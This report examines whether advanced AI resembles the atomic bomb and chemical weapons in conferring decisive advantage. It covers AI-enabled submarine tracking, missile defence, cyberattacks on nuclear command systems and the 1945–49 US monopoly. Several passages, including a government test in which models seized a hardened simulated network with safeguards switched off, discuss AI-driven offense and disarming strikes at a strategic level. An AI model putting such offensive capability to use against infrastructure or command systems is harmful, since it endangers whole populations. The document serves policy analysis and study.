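# Nuclear and Chemical Weapons as Analogies for Advanced AI: Decisive Advantage, Deterrence and Arms Control

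## What the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb claims

The nuclear analogy for artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of using the history of the atomic bomb to reason about advanced AI. Politicians, company heads and scholars have all used it. Some argue from it that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain power its rivals could not resist. Others argue from it that governments should control AI as they have tried to control the bomb. Chemical weapons come up less often, but they are a useful second precedent because the great powers built large arsenals of both weapons, then largely gave up their chemical weapons while keeping their nuclear ones.

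### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from Cold War strategy. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that lets one state secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals indefinitely. A state that could disable every foreign missile and stop anyone from building new ones would have such an advantage. The American monopoly on the bomb did not meet this demanding standard, because it lasted only four years.

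Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response whose harm to the actor would outweigh the benefit of the act. During the Cold War, the United States tried to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. Such a threat is weak if the attacker can first destroy the weapons behind it, so strategists put great weight on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the usual example because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which two states can each destroy the other even after being struck first.

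Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to more states or groups. For example, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a network that supplied uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Arms control covers any agreed or tacit limit on developing, making, holding or using a weapon. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors in to watch. These inspections were the treaty's form of verification, which is how parties to a limit check whether the others are keeping it.

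### Gas and the bomb in outline

German troops began large-scale gas warfare on 22 April 1915, when they released chlorine from thousands of cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. The British retaliated with chlorine that September, and by 1918 the armies on the Western Front had moved on to phosgene and mustard gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of such weapons but left states free to make and store them, and many did. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks during the Second World War but never used them against one another's armies. Iraq used gas in the 1980s against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds.

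The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes much further than the Geneva Protocol did. It bans its members from developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have and admit inspectors. Nearly every state has joined, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. However, Syria's government used chemical weapons even after it joined in 2013. Historians still argue about why the great powers renounced gas.

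At first, only the United States had the atomic bomb. Its wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, tested a device in New Mexico in July 1945, and the following month the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised those five as nuclear powers and bound its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all acquired them, though Israel does not admit to having them. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal, and tested a bomb in 2006. There are now nine nuclear states. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, the only country to have given up an arsenal it built itself. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly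 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki, but none of the nine states shows any sign of giving them up.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, used the analogy in its first recommendation. In USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all twelve commissioners endorsed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest minds at every task. Under their plan, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies the military's highest priority rating.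 Both steps concern how to get AGI quickly, and the recommendation does not cover what the United States would do with it afterwards. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, explained the strategic reasoning to Reuters, saying that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

The slogan stayed in use after the change of administration. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Wright was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a site that the original project built.

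People who want restraint cite the same history. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) collects several examples from the months after ChatGPT appeared. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that no material goes into bombs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants inside the United States. People have therefore used the comparison to justify a race, a worldwide inspectorate and a domestic licensing office, and they do not all have the same part of nuclear history in mind.

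Gibbons thinks the analogy also helps draw attention to the danger of leaving so much to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, and the heads of a few AI companies decide, more or less alone, when to release models that could eventually help to harm millions. But she notes that a launch kills directly and within the hour, whereas a released model does harm later, through the people who misuse it.

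### Four areas of research

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas by the problem each work tries to solve.

One group studies how a transformative technology emerges and how governments first try to control it. It draws on events of the 1940s: the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret, the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, and the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The lessons are mostly discouraging. Toby Ord, for example, concludes from the spying that even wartime secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind, and that a developer who puts off safety research until the last moment will therefore have little time for it.

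A larger strategic literature deals with rivalry between states. Hatz includes in it both Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and plans to restrict the supply of advanced chips as governments restrict uranium and plutonium. Some of this work uses formal models. Stafford and colleagues combined models of an arms race and a patent race, and found that spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. They also found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

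The remaining two areas, international agreements and domestic regulation, concern institutions. Writers on international agreements often refer to the IAEA, but most doubt that anyone could copy it for AI, since software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and governments disagree about the risks. Writers on domestic regulation are more hopeful. They borrow from the safety rules for nuclear power stations, which require an operator to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, and from nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident. These rules don't depend on AI resembling a weapon, since they would apply equally well to a technology with no military use.

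The 43 works lean towards people who find the comparison worthwhile, because Hatz included only publications that set out to learn from nuclear history and excluded those that discuss the analogy without working through a nuclear case. Her main conclusion is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid schemes that failed, and makes radical proposals respectable because serious people once made them about the bomb. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives much less support to the claim that AI will confer the power the bomb conferred. That claim is a prediction, and it holds only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that produce power.

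### Danger, power and governance

The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb often combines three claims: that AI is as dangerous as the bomb, that it gives its owner as much power, and that governments can control it by the same means. Any of these could be true without the others. Klyman and Piliero include all three in their list of similarities: both technologies pose catastrophic risks, both can transform warfare, and third parties can acquire both.

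A technology can be as dangerous as nuclear weapons but of little use for coercion. A highly contagious engineered virus might kill as many people as a nuclear war, but a government could hardly use it to coerce anyone, since the disease would spread to its own people. The scientists who signed the extinction letter were making a claim about danger, which implies nothing about which country would come out ahead.

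Helberg makes the claim about power. For it to be true, a lead in AI must turn into a military or economic lead, and rivals must be unable to copy it or retaliate before the leader has made its position permanent. This could happen even if AI never malfunctioned or killed anyone by accident. AI could also be very dangerous without much changing the balance between the great powers, if they all obtained it at about the same time or if their nuclear submarines still deterred attack.

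Klyman and Piliero grant the analogy one important point. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, an advanced model requires specialised chips, and few actors have either in quantity. But they think the differences matter more for governance. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can check for enrichment above civilian levels, but the same AI system that helps chemists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. States also do not own AI the way they own warheads. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Other critics add that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses across the economy as well as in war, rather than a discrete weapon.

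The claims about power and governance are also in tension, although advocates often make both. The more a state expects to gain from a technology, the less willing it will be to accept limits on it, and the more it will suspect limits that a rival proposes. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to this kind of suspicion, since the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. If that is right, a treaty on AI may have to wait until no state expects to win the race outright.

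From here on, this report focuses on power and governance. Judging how dangerous AI is requires other evidence, about how AI systems fail and what criminals could do with them. That danger matters to the comparison mainly where fear of an accident changes what states are willing to do.

### How capable AI is now

Much of the argument is about AI that nobody has built yet, so it matters how far current models are from it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures difficulty, not how long the model can work alone, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete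 Long Tasks* (2025) estimated a time horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, using much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to a news report on the update, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer half a year behind the leader has models with about a third of the leader's time horizon. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent,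 but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

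## Whether AI could cancel a rival's ability to retaliate

A country with far better AI than anyone else might have the world's richest economy and best army and still be unable to dictate terms to a rival that could destroy its cities. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker generally had to defeat an army before it could do the most harm to the population behind it. A nuclear state can destroy cities even if it loses every battle. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy. It no longer needs a great-power ally to deter an invasion, and American superiority in warheads, tanks and money has not persuaded it to stop building nuclear weapons.

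### When an advantage becomes decisive

A lead over a state that can retaliate is decisive only if the leader expects less retaliation than it is willing to accept. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

How much damage from retaliation a country would accept is a political question. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the two main views in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's arsenal would be no victory, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" school, which American policy has long followed, sees a huge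 difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If the damage limitation school is right, AI could matter well before it can find every missile. The threshold also depends on the government. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether nuclear deterrence would survive a large AI lead, points out that a democracy would want near certainty before attacking, while a government that cared less about its civilians might gamble on a smaller lead.

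Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that the leap in military capability has to be very fast. If it were slower, other states would build their own systems and keep up, or would see the danger early and interfere.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known account of what such a leap might bring, distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. The paper's examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, and new generations of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leader's will. It might come from sensors that reveal every submarine, or from a missile shield that stops every retaliatory strike.

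Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage, although subnuclear dominance would still be very valuable. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes what the United States might face if it lost the AI race but deterrence held. It could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It would probably also lose proxy wars, which the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win.

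### Finding submarines

To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker has to neutralize nearly all of its weapons at about the same time. Missile silos are the easiest to find because they cannot move, while missile submarines are the hardest because seawater blocks radar and almost every other electromagnetic signal. A searcher has to listen for low-frequency sound across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

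AI might help find submarines by combining clues that are too faint to use separately. A steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a wake pattern on the surface that satellite radar may pick up. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) proposes using a large constellation of radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, to look for wakes. Other satellites would fire laser pulses into the sea, which he says could reveal even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each contact.

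This plan relies heavily on drones because wakes show only in certain conditions and the lasers need clear weather, while clouds cover roughly two-thirds of the Earth at any time. Winter-Levy doubts that drones could fill this role soon, because most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

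The defender can also make the search harder. It can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers or jam sensors. It can also keep its submarines close to home, as Russia and China tend to do, where its own sensors and ships protect them. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests using fleets of drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans ever became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

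From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, which shows that an attacker's advantage in tracking submarines can last for years. But by Winter-Levy's account the US Navy never came close to being able to find them all at once, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

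### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting and make short moves at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a recognition system on.

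The attacker can bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it does not need the launcher's exact position. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, for example, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last sighting. That circle covers about 2,800 square kilometres, far too large an area to bombard for every truck. If the missile takes ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 310 square kilometres. Pimpale thinks that submarines close to the target could strike that quickly with missiles on low, fast trajectories, and that the radar satellites used to look for wakes could also provide frequent sightings of trucks.

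The same geometry helps the defender, because a truck that drives twice as fast quadruples the circle's area. Lalwani lists other options from work by the physicist Thomas MacDonald: nets over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. Winter-Levy thinks that states well behind the technological frontier could still protect their launchers, because measures such as netting don't require advanced AI. But these precautions make accidents more likely. Trucks carrying nuclear missiles are more likely to crash at high speed, and a state that fears for its communications may give junior officers authority to launch.

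### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence can make up for an imperfect attack, because interceptors might stop the few missiles that survive. Today's defences are far from able to stop a large retaliatory strike. They have to detect a launch, track missiles that travel through space at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy cites a possible American plan to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's.

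Pimpale argues that AI could let missile defence win an arms race by making interceptors cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses, because the other side can always add missiles more cheaply. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defence would win. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

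Pimpale's comparison assumes roughly one interceptor per missile. But satellites circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far from the launch site to help. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. At his hypothetical price, that comes to $160 million of interceptors for a $1 million missile. A constellation of 50,000 could stop about 30 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer of the faster-burning modern types. It would therefore be useful against the remnants of an arsenal but could not stop an intact one. Interceptors that strike later in flight avoid part of this problem, but they have to tell warheads from decoys.

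Better defences also give rivals a reason to find ways around them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean by itself, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. AI might help border police find the bombs, but no government could be sure it had found them all.

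### Silencing the command system

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of warning satellites, radars, bunkers, aircraft and radio links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders. Estimates of the American network's size range from more than 150 separate systems to more than 250. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit, and better AI would not change that.

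Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. An intruder might blind the warning system or delay orders long enough for the attacker to hunt down the remaining submarines and missile trucks. But the networks that carry warnings and orders are probably among the best protected in the world, and they use several kinds of equipment and software. An intruder would also have to stay inside undetected, perhaps for years, and could never test the attack on the real target, because a test might look like the start of a war.

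A hacker would find less to attack in the weapons themselves. Goldstein and Salib point out that the first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment, and that the weapons in the American arsenal are not networked. Fearon accepts that a cyberattack could disable weapons or communications. His example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges even though their control system was not connected to the internet. But he expects the effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

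Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, known in the West as Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if Moscow was destroyed, and Russia reportedly still maintains it.

### Why 95 percent is not enough

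A hypothetical example shows how much these routes depend on one another. Suppose the defender has 400 warheads and the attacker destroys each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average, 20 warheads survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 400, or about one in 800 million. For even a 50 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.998 per warhead.

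Missile defence improves the attacker's odds. If interceptors stop 90 percent of the surviving warheads, each of the original 400 has a 0.5 percent chance of reaching its target. On average two arrive, and the chance that none arrives is about 13 percent. The academic school holds that two destroyed cities are enough to deter almost any attack, while the damage-limitation school sees a great difference between two warheads arriving and 400.

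All of this assumes that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently of the others, which is rarely true. Warheads on the same submarine sink together. If the 400 warheads were spread evenly over ten submarines and the attacker had a 0.95 probability of sinking each one, the average number of surviving warheads would still be 20, but the chance of destroying them all would rise to about 60 percent. The other 40 percent of outcomes would be much worse for the attacker, since each surviving submarine would carry 40 warheads.

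The most important failure that could affect every weapon at once is the loss of launch orders. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a cyberattack blocks all launch orders for as long as the attacker needs. Even without missile defence, the chance of no retaliation rises from one in 800 million to 30 percent, while the average number of warheads fired falls only from 20 to 14. With the 90 percent shield as well, the chance that no warhead gets through is about 39 percent. One shared weakness can therefore matter more than a large improvement in finding weapons, so much depends on whether the command system has one.

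A single failure that affects many parts of the attack at once can also ruin the attacker. If there is a 10 percent chance that the AI tracking the weapons has a hidden flaw, or has mistaken the same set of decoys for real weapons everywhere, the attack has at most a 90 percent chance of succeeding, however well everything else works.

### The cyber findings of December 2026

Two announcements in the first week of December 2026 bear on whether AI could find such a shared weakness. One came from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built with strong security controls and without deliberately leaving a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every completed run, while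 the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Until April, no model had completed even the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions were favourable, though, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the attacker a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

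The test shows that a model can find a route into a hardened network that the network's designers did not know about, and can do so cheaply enough to try many times. It doesn't show that a model could cross the physical gap that separates much of a nuclear command network from the internet, or stay hidden for months from staff whose job is to look for intruders. A company network is also a single target, while an attacker on a nuclear state would have to silence several independent channels at once. The institute's result makes the illustration's 30 percent easier to imagine but gives no reason to choose it over 3 percent or 0.3 percent.

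The other announcement concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs will not remove them. The companies told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They judged that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, were safe. Both companies had originally allowed several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

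On 2 December, three US federal agencies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The National Security Agency, which protects the government's most sensitive networks, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice that day. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the companies' statement as strong evidence that no general collapse of cryptography is coming soon. Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and had found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES,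 a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

If a nuclear state used one of the affected algorithms to authenticate its launch orders, an enemy might in principle forge or block them. Nobody outside a few governments knows whether any state does. As a defence, Fearon suggests printing tables of random codes and giving copies only to the sender and the receiver. If the codes are truly random, stay secret and are used only once, no mathematical discovery or amount of intelligence will help an enemy work out the next one. The more realistic danger may be that an enemy reads ordinary messages about repairs, supplies and crews, which could help it locate submarines and trucks.

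This episode also shows how a countermeasure race can go well for the defender. The companies told the government, the government warned everyone, and a replacement already existed. A government that made the same discovery in secret could have read other countries' messages for years.

### Whether countermeasures can keep up

Optimists and pessimists about deterrence disagree mostly about speed. Winter-Levy frames the question as whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, there will be periods when a rival's arsenal is vulnerable.

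According to Goldstein and Salib, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent systems will find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* supports the general idea with a Cold War counterfactual. Long-range missiles arrived gradually, so each side had time to build submarines and other protected forces. If the United States had possessed a fully developed missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been much more tempted to strike first. An AI lead that compressed decades of military research into a few years could create a similar situation.

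Fearon's main objection is that research alone does not put anything in orbit, because somebody still has to build factories, train crews and settle thousands of practical disputes. Pimpale answers by using the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their cost is intellectual work that AI could do. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. But even if both categories fell to zero, total costs would still be between a third and a half of what they are now. The rest of a tenfold cut would have to come from production. Pimpale argues that some of it could, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for more than $100,000 while containing a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. His forecast of cheaper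 satellites seems plausible to me, but the accounts are not enough to support the tenfold figure.

The visibility of the leader's progress matters as much as its speed. New satellites, interceptors and fleets of drones are hard to hide and take years to build, so other states have time to respond. Winter-Levy notes that better analysis of data a state already collects could arrive suddenly, with no outward sign. Very fast progress is therefore most dangerous in tasks that depend mostly on software, such as tracking mobile missile launchers and breaking into networks. Finding submarines and intercepting missiles depend more on hardware, so the rival should get more warning.

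Warning helps a state only if it can act on it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, even after winning the race to AGI, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a huge arsenal but little capacity to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that it will decline until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries, which makes them easier to disarm or pressure. Winter-Levy is less sure that economic weight is enough to coerce such states. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they still cannot make it do much against its will.

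This reflects a deeper disagreement about how to reason about superintelligence. Fearon objects that if AI may have any power the laws of physics allow, no policy can be shown to work, so he looks for limits. For example, if a general chooses his line of attack by tossing a coin in private, even a very clever computer cannot predict his choice until he gives the order. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and they compare humans who speculate about these matters to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Their point is a good reason not to be confident that deterrence will survive, but it doesn't help us estimate when or how deterrence would fail. Fearon's limits at least apply to the methods proposed so far.

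Even when countermeasures work, adding warheads and decoys and speeding up launch procedures amounts to an arms race. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also suggests that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to integrate AI into their forces in dangerous ways.

### Staking a country on an untried system

Lalwani asks what would happen if the technology worked and an adviser told the American president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to believe that the system was right and had identified every decoy, and then order hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches. No one could rehearse the attack, and a small error might lead to the destruction of several cities.

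This reply is strong, but it covers less than it first appears to, because a state can test parts of the plan in peacetime. It can set its trackers to find its own submarines, or follow foreign ones for years and check the tracks whenever a boat returns to port. But it cannot test whether all the parts will work in the same half hour against an enemy that has just raised the alarm. Fearon adds that a forecast of success would rest on simulations, and that nobody could easily tell a good forecast from a misleading one, even if a very capable AI had made it.

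The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested the design in a full explosion. But Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so a dud would have done the United States little harm. The harm from a failed strike on a nuclear power could outweigh any likely gain, which is why Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely even if AI improves the odds of success. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union even when only the United States had nuclear weapons and the risk was far smaller.

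His argument is weaker in a crisis. If a leader believes that the enemy is about to fire, the alternative to a risky attack is absorbing the full enemy arsenal rather than continued peace. Even a poorly tested system that might destroy 95 percent of that arsenal could look attractive. The enemy's leaders can work this out too, and may decide to fire before they lose the chance.

A state might also try to benefit from the ability to disarm its rivals without using it. Pimpale expects such a state to have enormous leverage in any negotiation, but that depends on whether its rivals believe it has the ability. They know where their own weapons and decoys are, so they might well dismiss the threat as a bluff. They are less able to tell whether someone has already broken into their command network.

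## What a temporary monopoly is worth and how it ends

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. Those four years are the best evidence of what a country can gain from a temporary monopoly on a weapon that looks decisive, and the United States gained surprisingly little.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The US nuclear arsenal was tiny at first. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official totals, and *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the American environmental group NRDC, gives higher ones.

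| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|--|--|--|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The build-up came late on both counts. The official table shows four new bombs in 1947, 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile was probably parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. New designs helped production recover by getting more explosive power out of the same plutonium and enriched uranium. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes tests in the Marshall Islands in the spring of 1948, where one new design released nearly twice the energy of the first bomb.

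Only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew these numbers. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that set up the commission, did not. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

The bombs also needed specially converted aircraft, because an ordinary B-29 bomber could not carry one. Converting the first took 6,000 hours of work, and according to Air & Space's *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb*, the air force converted only 65 in all. Most of the bombers in the war plans would have flown from Britain. According to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*, a plan called Trojan required 147 atomic bombs for 70 Soviet cities, nearly three times the official stockpile for 1948.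 Its successor required 220, and planners estimated that in daylight raids about 70 percent of the bombs would reach the right target areas.

The historian Holloway points out in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb. American leaders hoped that its mere existence would make Stalin easier to deal with. The first test came in London in September 1945, when the Allied foreign ministers met to discuss the peace settlement. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which Soviet troops occupied. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he even joked about the bomb to his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, who brushed it off. Stalin thought any concession would look weak and invite more pressure, so he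 told his diplomats to be stubborn. The meeting ended without agreement. The following year Moscow also rejected the Baruch Plan, and in February 1948 communists took full control of Czechoslovakia.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes into West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Europe in July, which Holloway considers the most overt use of the bomb to support American diplomacy in these years. None of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. The bombers may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting at the planes supplying the city, though nobody can show that they did. The blockade lasted another ten months, and Stalin lifted it only after the airlift had provided the city with food and coal through the winter.

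Holloway thinks the monopoly gave the Americans the confidence to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend Western Europe. He thinks it made Soviet leaders more careful about starting a war but also less willing to compromise, because they feared looking easy to intimidate.

The American monopoly made the Soviets hurry. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned a small research effort into a crash programme. On 29 August 1949, his scientists tested a bomb roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki (Carnegie Council, 2010). The test came twenty months later than the Soviet government had planned but years earlier than the CIA had estimated.

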